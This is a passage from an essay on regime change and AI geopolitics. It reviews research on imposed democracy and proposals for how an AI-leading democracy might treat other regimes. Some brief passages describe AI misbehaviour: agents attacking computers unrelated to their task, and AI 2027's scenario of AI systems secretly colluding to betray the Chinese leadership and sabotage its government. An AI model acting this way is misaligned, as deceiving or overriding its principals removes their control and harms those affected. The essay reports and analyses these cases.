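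The second reply weakens Mearsheimer's theory. The United States still has the elections, courts and constitutional protection of individual rights that made it liberal in 1991. If a change of president is enough to put it outside the theory, then its institutions do not produce the crusading impulse by themselves, and the beliefs of whoever governs matter more than he allows. According to a Brookings assessment, it is doubtful that even a different administration would return to Joe Biden's language of democracy against autocracy. If a later president did return to it, the same country would have dropped and resumed its mission without any great change in its relative power, which neither Mearsheimer's theory nor Wohlforth's would explain well.

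## Does imposing liberal government by force work?

A liberal state that gives up regime change because its attempts keep failing is being prudent rather than tolerant. Mearsheimer's hope that an unrivalled power will eventually tire of crusading depends on continued failure, and so does Mill's main reason for letting peoples win their own freedom. In Boston Review, a critic of the political scientist Alexander Downes notes that Downes calls forcible regime change ineffective without arguing that it is wrong, and asks what would follow if it "worked, or could be made to work". The causes of failure matter as much as the failure rate, because a more powerful state might remove some of them.

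### Democracy after seventy regime changes

Downes and Jonathan Monten, another American political scientist, studied the results statistically in *Forced to Be Free* (Monten and Downes, 2013). They examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state used force or threats to remove the effective leader of another, which remained formally independent afterwards. They excluded annexations and failed coups. They included cases whether or not the intervener wanted democracy, so the list contains the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 as well as the occupation of Japan.

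States do not choose their targets at random. If they mostly overthrow governments in poor, divided countries, many of those countries would have stayed undemocratic anyway, and simply comparing them with the rest of the world would make regime change look worse than it is. Downes and Monten dealt with this by matching countries that had undergone regime change with countries that had not but were similar in the domestic conditions that affect democracy.

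On average, countries where foreigners removed the leader gained little democracy compared with similar countries, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies, where elected government is secure. Downes and Monten add, in their summary for policymakers, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, that democracies got no better results than dictatorships when they intervened, and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

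In *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, Denison (2020) cites a starker figure from the same research: only three of twenty-eight American regime changes produced a lasting democracy. He wrote the paper for the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most American interventions. The figure is a poor guide to how often attempts to install a democracy fail, because it includes cases such as Iran and Chile, where Washington was not trying to install one.

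Downes and Monten separate interventions that only remove a leader from those that also build new institutions, such as by sponsoring elections. Removing only the leader is least likely to lead to democracy. The replacement often has no broad following at home, depends on the foreign power, and will not risk an election he might lose. The shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both ruled as dictators after coups. American policy in Venezuela also began with removing only the leader, in January 2026.

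Building institutions seems to work better, though how much better is unclear. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that efforts to change institutions are strongly associated with democracy across all 6,618 observations, but much more weakly in the matched comparison. If institution-building had no effect, a link as strong as the matched one would still appear by chance up to one time in ten, and researchers usually accept no more than one in twenty. Peceny agrees with Downes and Monten that the matched comparison deserves more weight. But few interveners have seriously tried to build democratic institutions, so even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect.

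Peceny also questions the list of cases. It omits the 1995 settlement in Bosnia, the UN peacekeeping missions after which several countries became democracies, and El Salvador in the 1980s, where Washington pushed a friendly government to liberalise without deposing anyone. Including these cases would make outside efforts look more successful, though in most of them outsiders worked with a local government or with parties to a peace agreement. The list also omits failures, such as American support for Angolan rebels who never took power. Peceny suspects that a longer list would give much the same result, but says nobody can be sure.

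The political scientist William Nomikos challenged how Downes and Monten had classified their cases. He moved some of them into a category he called "foreign-imposed democratization" and ran a new analysis of its effect. Downes and Monten replied in the same exchange (Nomikos, Downes and Monten, *Correspondence*, 2013). A separate category makes sense, because coups that installed dictators are poor evidence about a policy of building democracies. But cases have to be classified by what the intervener did at the time, because classifying them by outcome would guarantee that the policy appeared to succeed. A smaller category also gives West Germany and Japan more influence over the average.

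Downes and Monten conclude that conditions in the target country matter more than what the intervener does. Sponsoring elections achieves little unless the country is already economically developed, is fairly homogeneous, and has had representative government before. Outsiders also succeed when they restore a democracy that a foreign occupier had interrupted, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1945, but these cases are little evidence that outsiders can create one.

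Downes and Monten call the result a paradox, because weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. A government that used their findings to decide where to intervene would have the most reason to spare countries like Afghanistan. It would have much less reason to spare a rich, homogeneous dictatorship that once had a parliament, even if the dictatorship was fairly mild. Rawls would forbid invading such a country if it respected human rights and threatened nobody, however good the chances of success.

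### Civil war and relations with the intervener

An intervention that fails to produce a democracy can also leave a country worse off. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2021) lists 120 leaders whom foreign governments removed between 1816 and 2008. In a short account of the book, Downes (2022) reports that regime change more than doubles the probability that a civil war breaks out in the target country over the next ten years.

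| Type of regime change | Effect on the probability of civil war within ten years |
|---|---|
| Installs a new leader, usually an autocrat | More than triples it |
| Installs a new leader and builds institutions | Raises it by a smaller amount |
| Restores the most recent leader | None |

According to Responsible Statecraft's review of Downes's book, interveners have usually chosen the most dangerous type of regime change, replacing one leader with another. The book estimates that about a third of countries had a civil war within ten years of regime change. An earlier Downes essay, excerpted as Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, put the share at more than 40 percent.

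Some of these wars would have happened anyway, since Owen found that states tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable. But restoring a former leader did not make civil war more likely, even though it often followed a coup, when the country was also unstable. This suggests that installing a new ruler adds to the risk.

Covert operations do no better. Denison cites research by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, which found that covert American operations during the Cold War replaced the target's leader 39 percent of the time, against 66 percent for open ones. In more than 55 percent of the covert cases, the target's government carried out a mass killing within ten years. Some of those governments would have killed their opponents without any foreign plot, but the figure gives little reason to think covert action is gentler.

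Regime change also damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them, according to Downes and O'Rourke's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016). They counted threats, displays of force, clashes and wars between the two states in the five or ten years afterwards. Covert regime change led to more of these disputes, as did installing only a new leader. Installing a new leader while also building institutions made no clear difference, and restoring a former leader led to fewer disputes.

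Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison*, points out that where regime change raised the probability of conflict, it did so by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year, and that many of the results are fragile. He thinks a reasonable reader could conclude that regime change has almost no effect on conflict. But an extra two points a year for ten years adds up to a nearly one in five chance of an additional dispute, which would matter to a government deciding whether to invade.

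Hashimoto has more serious doubts about the method. Downes and O'Rourke had no data on open attempts that failed. It is also hard to separate the effects of regime change from those of the hostility that led to it, because the two states would probably have had more disputes than most pairs anyway. Hashimoto also cites earlier work, some of it his own, showing that regimes imposed at the end of major wars prolonged peace between the former enemies.

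Still, neither side has found strong evidence that regime change generally makes the intervener safer. Even if liberal leaders are right that democracies keep the peace with one another, regime change rarely produces a democracy.

### Two successes and two failures

Supporters of intervention usually cite West Germany and Japan, and opponents cite Iraq and Afghanistan. Downes and Monten's three conditions separate the two pairs quite well.

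| Country | Economy before the intervention | Main social divisions | Earlier representative government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Industrial, though in ruins | Little ethnic or linguistic diversity | The Weimar Republic, 1919–33 | Stable democracy since 1949 |
| Japan | Industrial, though in ruins | Little ethnic or linguistic diversity | Party governments for much of the 1920s | Stable democracy since the occupation |
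| Iraq | Oil income, after years of war and sanctions | Shia Arabs, Sunni Arabs and Kurds | A weak parliament under the monarchy, until 1958 | Regular elections, with repeated sectarian violence |
| Afghanistan | Among the poorest in the world | Pashtuns, Tajiks, Hazaras, Uzbeks and others | A brief constitutional period, 1964–73 | Elected governments until the Taliban returned in 2021 |

The Americans sponsored elections and a new constitution in all four countries, so institution-building alone cannot explain the difference. West Germany and Japan met all three conditions, while Iraq and Afghanistan fully met none, so comparing these cases does not show which condition mattered most.

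James Dobbins and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that success depended most on the time, soldiers and money the intervener committed. Denison replies that by 2014 the United States had spent more on rebuilding Afghanistan than on the entire Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. That is a good answer about money but not about soldiers, because occupied Germany had far more foreign troops relative to its population than Afghanistan ever did.

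The political scientist David Edelstein stresses the importance of a common enemy. People put up with an occupier who protects them from someone they fear more, and the same threat gives the occupier a reason to stay. Many West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union. Iraqis had no enemy that united them behind the Americans, and several of the Shia parties that won power in Baghdad had close ties to Iran, which Washington regarded as a threat.

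If Edelstein is right, the best-known successes were helped considerably by the occupied people's fear of a rival great power. An unrivalled power may find it harder to win over the people it occupies, because they have no such rival to fear.

Downes and Monten estimated in 2013 that the Iraq war had killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, conservatively, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. They put its financial cost at over 4.5 trillion dollars, including interest and veterans' future medical care. By Freedom House's ratings, Iraq was then barely more democratic than it had been under Saddam Hussein. It has continued to elect parliaments since, so the ratings may understate what changed, but few people would say the result justified the deaths and spending.

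### Why imposed governments fail

Mearsheimer stresses the obstacle of nationalism, which can lead people to fight a government that foreigners installed even if they disliked the old one. Downes adds a more practical cause of resistance, which he calls military disintegration. When an invasion breaks up the defeated army, thousands of armed men scatter through the country or across a border, where the old leaders can recruit them. This happened in Iraq in 2003 and on Afghanistan's border with Pakistan after 2001. The German and Japanese armies, by contrast, surrendered on their governments' orders and handed over their weapons.

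Soldiers who have lost their position may fight even when the old regime was hated. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and quickly drove out the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement whose rule had killed well over a million people. The movement's leaders escaped to the Thai border with many of their fighters and fought an insurgency for another decade.

Interveners also tend to know too little about the country. Denison, citing research by Melissa Willard-Foster, explains that their information often comes from exiles and opposition leaders, who have an incentive to make regime change sound easy. According to the US Army's history of the Iraq war, the exile Ahmed Chalabi helped convince American officials that Iraqis would greet the invaders with parades. Donald Rumsfeld said the fighting might last "five days or five weeks or five months", but no longer. Denison adds that officials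 become less willing to listen to evidence against war once they have decided on it, so better intelligence might not have helped much.

A leader installed by a foreign government has what Downes calls "competing principals". He answers both to that government and to his own people. The two usually want different things, and either can bring him down. Guatemala had this problem after the American-backed coup of 1954. President Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, who took office four years later, let the CIA train Cuban exiles there to fight Fidel Castro. This pleased Washington but angered many Guatemalan officers, some of whom rebelled in November 1960. The civil war that followed lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people.

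Hamid Karzai had the same problem in Afghanistan. The United States had engineered his selection as interim leader in 2001, and he won an election in 2004. His public criticism of American military operations gained him support among Afghans but ruined his relations with the US government. In 2014 he told an American newspaper to give that government "my anger, my extreme anger".

Downes's argument is a particular problem for a liberal intervener, because free elections give the public more power over the leader. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs concluded that interveners therefore prefer obedient dictators, even when they claim to want democracy. Peceny thinks Downes and Monten's data count against this conclusion, because several democracies made serious efforts to build democratic institutions. In Iraq, Washington both held elections and pressed hard for Ayad Allawi to become interim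 prime minister in 2004 and for Nouri al-Maliki to become prime minister in 2006.

Finally, interveners usually want to leave. In the essay reposted by Artepolítica, Downes argues that they often lack the will to stay indefinitely in the face of violent resistance, which encourages their opponents to keep fighting. The United States stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years but kept announcing that it would leave, so the Taliban could wait for it to go. When Barack Obama announced in December 2009 that he was sending 30,000 more soldiers, he said in the same speech that troops would start coming home in July 2011.

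American troops are still in Germany and Japan, more than eighty years after the war. Supporters of longer commitments sometimes treat this as the reason those occupations succeeded, but the long stay may be as much a result of the success as a cause of it, because it is much easier to keep soldiers in a country where nobody is shooting at them.

### Countries that reformed in order to join

Another respondent to Downes in Boston Review argues that states and citizens influence politics in other countries all the time, so the question is how to intervene rather than whether to. The European Union's eastward enlargement is the best example of doing so without force. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, and Croatia in 2013. To join, they had to meet the EU's democratic conditions and adopt a huge body of European law. None of the eleven has had a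 civil war since joining, and most are still secure democracies.

The obstacles that ruin many imposed governments were much weaker there. No foreign army had broken up the old government. Elected politicians and local officials, who knew their own countries, wrote the new laws. Leaders still had to satisfy both outsiders and voters, but the two mostly wanted the same things. In 2003, voters approved membership by referendum in all eight countries that joined the following year. Membership also had no end date, so opponents of reform could not wait for the foreigners to leave.

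The comparison is somewhat unfair to military intervention, because these were relatively easy cases. Most of the applicants were middle-income countries, and several had been parliamentary democracies for a time between the world wars. But Estonia and Latvia had large Russian-speaking minorities, many of whom lacked citizenship after independence. Both countries eased their citizenship rules, partly under pressure from European institutions, and remained democratic and peaceful. Social division may be less dangerous when no outsider has just put one community in power over another.

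The method also depends on the government wanting to join the EU and believing that it can. Turkey began membership talks in 2005, but its chances of joining faded and its government became more authoritarian. The EU has less influence over a country once it has joined. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government weakened Hungary's courts and independent media, and the other members struggled to stop it. The method offers little to people whose rulers would lose power by reforming, as in North Korea.

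### What a stronger intervener could change

Greater strength would solve some of these problems. An army with enough soldiers to guard arsenals, control borders and keep defeated troops in paid, supervised units could prevent much of the scattering that Downes describes. A state that lost fewer soldiers and spent a smaller share of its income on an occupation could stay longer, and its enemies would have less reason to wait for it to leave. A stronger state could also check what exiles told it, though its leaders would still have to be willing to hear bad news.

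Other obstacles come mainly from the society itself. No amount of force can give a country past experience of representative government, or make Sunni Arabs trust a parliament that Shia parties will control after every election. An intervener could pay for economic development, but that usually takes decades. The effect of force on nationalist resentment is less clear, because a larger army can make resistance look hopeless but also give people more reason to resist.

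A stronger state could also protect an unpopular leader from his own people. Hashimoto notes that Downes and O'Rourke expect imposed rulers to last when an autocratic intervener gives them repressive institutions, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe, where its allies held power for four decades. A liberal state that copied this would get a loyal government that was not liberal. If it allowed free elections instead, its extra power would not make the voters agree with it, and it would eventually have to accept a government it disliked or overrule the election.

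## What writers on AI want a leading democracy to do about other regimes

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect it to give one country a lead at least as large as the one the United States had after 1991, and they mostly want that country to be a democracy. They disagree about how it should then treat countries with other kinds of government. Their ideas range from a promise not to interfere in China to a scenario in which AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government.

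These writers expect a large lead because AI can help to build better AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) of a "runaway advantage" for whoever is ahead when this begins. He compared a war between a country with very powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, makes an economic version of the argument in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Two economies that both grow by 3 percent a year keep the same relative size. If AI does most of the work, including the research, an economy may grow faster the bigger it gets. A country with a modest lead would then pull further ahead every year without conquering anyone.

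No country is in that position yet. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at about sixteen to one and reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

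A six-month software lead is far from AI supremacy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small edge in AI models becomes military domination when power also depends on factories, energy, engineers and alliances. He adds that if AI became strong enough to outweigh all of these, there would be little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

### What the American government wants

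The Trump administration wants to win the AI race but has not made the spread of democracy one of its aims. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in it Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The administration promises to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It expects partners to support its export controls, but it does not ask them to hold elections. Two months earlier, on a visit to Abu Dhabi, Trump announced a large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

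The administration wants to hold back China above all, though its policy on chip exports has wavered. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A month later Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings.

In September 2026 Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, relates these remarks to a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the bigger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which both countries gain from an agreement to slow down,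 and Trump and Bessent described that advantage as total.

Washington and Beijing have still managed to negotiate. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which does not require China to change its political system. Axios (September 2026), in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", reported plans for further talks.

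This policy leaves other regimes alone in the sense that it does not try to convert them. It is closer to indifference than to toleration, and a government that refused to join the American alliance could not expect the same treatment as the Emirates.

### Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI far more capable than people could arrive by the end of the decade, and that a lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as America's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wants the American government to take over the most advanced AI work, protect it from Chinese spies and get well ahead.

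Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who could build such systems. He thinks that they would agree because they would know they had lost, and that the offer might prevent a desperate attack on American laboratories.

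Such a deal is not toleration in Cohen's strict sense. Chinese leaders might not care about Washington's motive if it kept its promise, but they would have good reason to doubt that it would. In Ikenberry's account, winners reassure weaker states by joining institutions that limit the winners' own power, whereas the winner Aschenbrenner describes would be too strong for anyone to hold to its word. A Chinese government would have to trust every later American president as well as the one who signed the deal.

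The deal is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's own warning that a dictator with such AI could use loyal machines as soldiers and police and never lose power. Sharing only peaceful uses would help less than it seems, because software that can read millions of medical records can also read millions of private messages. By sharing AI, the United States might therefore make a dictatorship permanent, even if it kept its promise to leave the regime alone.

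Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), object to the race that would have to precede any such deal. They argue that anyone who thinks advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage must also expect rivals to consider war to prevent it. AI that powerful could also escape its makers' control, or give a few people in the winning country enough power to undermine its democracy. They think the United States is therefore unlikely to reach the point where it could make a generous offer as a liberal state.

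### Rivals who would not allow a winner

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. They argue that other great powers would see an American bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival, whatever the Americans intended. Those powers would start with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres.

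Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual destruction that deterred nuclear war. They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. They also want the great powers to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The United States would live with the Chinese government much as it lived with the Soviet one, because it would have no safe alternative.

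If they are right, no state will achieve AI supremacy, and the question of how its holder should treat others will not arise. Much depends on whether rivals could tell in time that a country was pulling ahead. The New Indian Express columnist, criticising a different proposal, points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Spies inside the companies might do better than satellites, but a government relying on uncertain reports could attack too late or over a false alarm.

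Amodei has a different worry about relying on deterrence. He thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks a country might gain control of others through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that no single step would seem to justify a nuclear response.

He also objects that, even if deterrence works, several powers with equally good AI could each repress their own people without fear of revolt, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore wants to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens no other country. A realist could not accept that aim, since it concerns how governments treat their own citizens, but Mearsheimer would recognise it as the usual liberal reason for interfering in other countries.

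### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei set out an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by blocking their access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and to offer a share in the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster growth, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot).

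Amodei hopes that more and more countries would accept the bargain, isolating the worst adversaries. Eventually they too would be better off giving up competition with the democracies "to receive all the benefits and not fight a superior foe". If the lead lasted, he thinks the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's hopes for the final triumph of liberal democracy come true.

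On its face, this is a bargain with dictators, because Amodei says an adversary must stop competing to receive the benefits and does not say it must hold elections. But he also wants democracies to give people in those countries uncensored information and AI services that their governments could not block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000. This would be "a wind at the backs of dissidents and reformers across the world".

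A ruler who accepted the bargain would therefore escape a war while his new partners equipped his opponents. An AI that could advise every protester at any hour would do more for them than American funding did for Milošević's opponents. Amodei would answer that he wants a level playing field more than a campaign, since he writes that democracies probably would not need to spread propaganda, only to counter attacks and let information flow freely. Cohen's definition allows persuasion, and truthful news is close to persuasion, but coaching people to bring down a government is harder to describe as persuasion.

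Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is less willing to override other countries' choices. He hopes that AI could give poor countries excellent economic advice, and asks how to get governments to use it "while respecting the principle of self-determination". He also thinks it is wrong to force people to accept the benefits of AI. He seems to respect a country's choices less when its government is a dictatorship that he sees as a danger to others.

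*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Three months later one of its co-authors, Eric Schmidt, warned with Hendrycks and Wang that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. The two positions are compatible only if the democratic advantage stays small enough for rivals to tolerate.

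In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests. He reports that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people. A coalition that raced to build it would probably lose control before it could benefit from any lead, so there would be no victorious democracies to offer the carrot.

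Amodei's offer of shared benefits may also attract fewer countries than he expects. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, writes that developing countries which rely on Chinese goods and investment will not join a bloc against China. If Chinese firms offer cheaper AI models, he thinks, "lectures from Washington about the communist menace will fall on deaf ears", especially if the United States offers no alternative. Amodei's shared benefits are meant to be that alternative. The 80,000 Hours account suggests that they would face strong competition, since Chinese companies already let anyone download most of their best models for free.

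### From the carrot to the hotline

In January 2026 Amodei put much more weight on the danger. None of the five defences he listed against AI-enabled autocracy repeats the offer to adversaries. He wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants them to use AI to defend countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan, and to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition with a large enough lead could then contain autocracies and limit what they do with AI.

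Helping intelligence services goes further than helping dissidents, because it is a form of covert action. Amodei does not explain how far the disruption should go, so a government could read him as recommending anything from exposing corrupt officials to supporting a coup.

Amodei also proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and thinks some cases of mass surveillance, mass propaganda and attacks with autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity. Like Rawls's category of outlaw states, this condemns a government for particular abuses and would leave a mild monarchy alone. Amodei then describes an "even stronger version", in which "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution.

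He does not clearly endorse the stronger version. He presents it as something history might bring about, and he does not call for anyone to overthrow the remaining autocracies. But that version would leave no room for Rawls's decent peoples. A consultative kingdom that respected basic rights would be unacceptable because of what its rulers could do with AI, even if they had never done it.

Amodei does not fully trust democracies. He ranks them just behind the Chinese Communist Party in his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and would let them use it for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats this as the essay's central idea. The rule mainly protects citizens of democracies from their own governments. It is much less clear what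 the rule forbids democracies to do to foreigners, since autocracies also disrupt other countries from within.

By September 2026 Amodei had a more urgent concern. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He proposes three steps:

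- Every leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step had almost no place in his earlier essays. In January he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. In September he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Under such an agreement, the Chinese government would be a partner in avoiding accidents, whatever it does to its own citizens.

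In the same essay, Amodei still sought to keep America ahead, calling for tighter restrictions on chips and measures against the copying of American models. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his hope that these would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) welcomed the new hotline but insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

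Chinese commentators found this contradictory. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed interviews by Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, complained that Amodei had mixed safety with commercial interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as accusing Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

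State media would probably attack any American restrictions, but Western critics made similar points. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI Cold War. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks the arguments for export controls may be sound, but doubts that Chinese officials will negotiate after Amodei called their country a "grave danger". Falcucci would start from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in Cold War arms talks.

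The New Indian Express columnist also argues from the Leuven model. In one of its four situations, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The columnist says Amodei assumes this situation and tries to solve it by cutting off chips. But in the model, the country behind stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, so sharing evidence about dangerous AI with Beijing should matter more than it does in Amodei's essay.

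*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be about twice as long if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. If that is right, Washington could reduce the danger without an agreement with Beijing, and would have one less practical reason to deal with the Chinese government on equal terms.

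### Keeping the leader democratic

These proposals assume that the leading democracy stays democratic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought question this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A would-be dictator has always needed many soldiers and officials to obey him, and some may refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this protection, even in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, and they want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that no president or chief executive controls them alone.

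Amodei shares the concern and worries that too few people could have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. This matters to other countries too, because a state that lost its courts and elections after gaining AI supremacy would keep the power to remake its neighbours but lose any liberal reason for restraint.

Spreading power inside the leading country would make it harder for one person to start an operation against another government in secret, and would give opponents a chance to object before it was over. But this would not by itself protect foreigners. Congress, for example, voted for the Iraq war by large majorities.

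### The fall of the Chinese government in *AI 2027*

The most complete account of a regime's replacement is in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast written as fiction, which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. It has two endings. In one, American and Chinese companies race each other and AI kills nearly everyone. In the more hopeful one, the leading American company slows down long enough to make its AI trustworthy and still stays ahead of China.

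In this ending, while the United States and China negotiate a peace treaty, the Chinese AI secretly agrees with the American AI to betray the Chinese leadership in return for resources in space. Around 2030, protests for democracy spread across China, and AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to stop them. A bloodless coup follows, and then elections. Something similar happens in other countries, and many of them join a world government that is called the United Nations but answers to the United States.

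Kokotajlo and his colleagues clearly prefer this to the extinction of humanity, and they describe the coup warmly. But they write that they do not endorse many of the actions in either ending, so it would be unfair to treat the story as their plan for China. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My Response to AI 2027* (2025) that they underrate defensive technology, such as better protection against cyberattacks and disease. If many countries had good defences, it would be harder for a single AI to take them over, and there would be less reason to hope for a friendly power that dominated everyone.

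The hopeful ending resembles Walzer's story of the Swedish chemical, except that nobody rewrites the minds of the Chinese protesters, who may well want democracy. But the two AI systems have planned these events for years, and a reader cannot tell how much of the movement is the protesters' own doing. Mill thought that citizens had to win their own freedom to keep it, whereas these protesters succeed mostly because the AI systems disarm their government.

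In the story, Chinese leaders sign a treaty with a stronger United States and lose power in a coup a few years later, because the AI that advised them had already changed sides. A Chinese official who read it would have one more reason to distrust the kind of guarantee that Aschenbrenner wants to offer Beijing.

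## Would a liberal state with AI supremacy leave other regimes alone?

After 1991 the United States left many regimes it disliked in power, often because removing them would have been dangerous, expensive or unlikely to work. AI supremacy would weaken some of these obstacles more than others. No state has AI supremacy yet, so the evidence comes from earlier weapons, experiments with current AI, and forecasts.

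### The checks on intervention

Rival powers would no longer restrain a state with AI supremacy, because by definition none of them could resist it. It is uncertain whether any state can get that far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear nuclear weapons, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those. Katzke and Futerman write in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually.

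The United States already had something close to subnuclear dominance over Iraq and Serbia, so an AI lead that gave it only this kind of dominance would change little for countries like those. Russia, China and North Korea would still have their nuclear deterrents. Only a strategic monopoly would expose them, and nobody knows whether AI can provide one.

There is much better evidence that AI would reduce the holder's own casualties, because earlier remote weapons have already done so. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that the troops would leave Somalia. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for seventy-eight days without losing anyone in combat. Autonomous weapons could make ground wars almost as safe for the side that owns them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*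 (2024) warns that this would make it easier to win support at home for aggression, and that the extra wars could kill more people than the machines save by making each war less deadly.

Cost was never a strong check on regime change, since the United States spent trillions of dollars in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI supremacy would probably weaken that check further. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect this to more than double average incomes, even before counting what robots would produce. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, gives a more extreme example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten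 years. No large economy has ever grown nearly this fast, so the examples only show what would follow if the forecasts were right.

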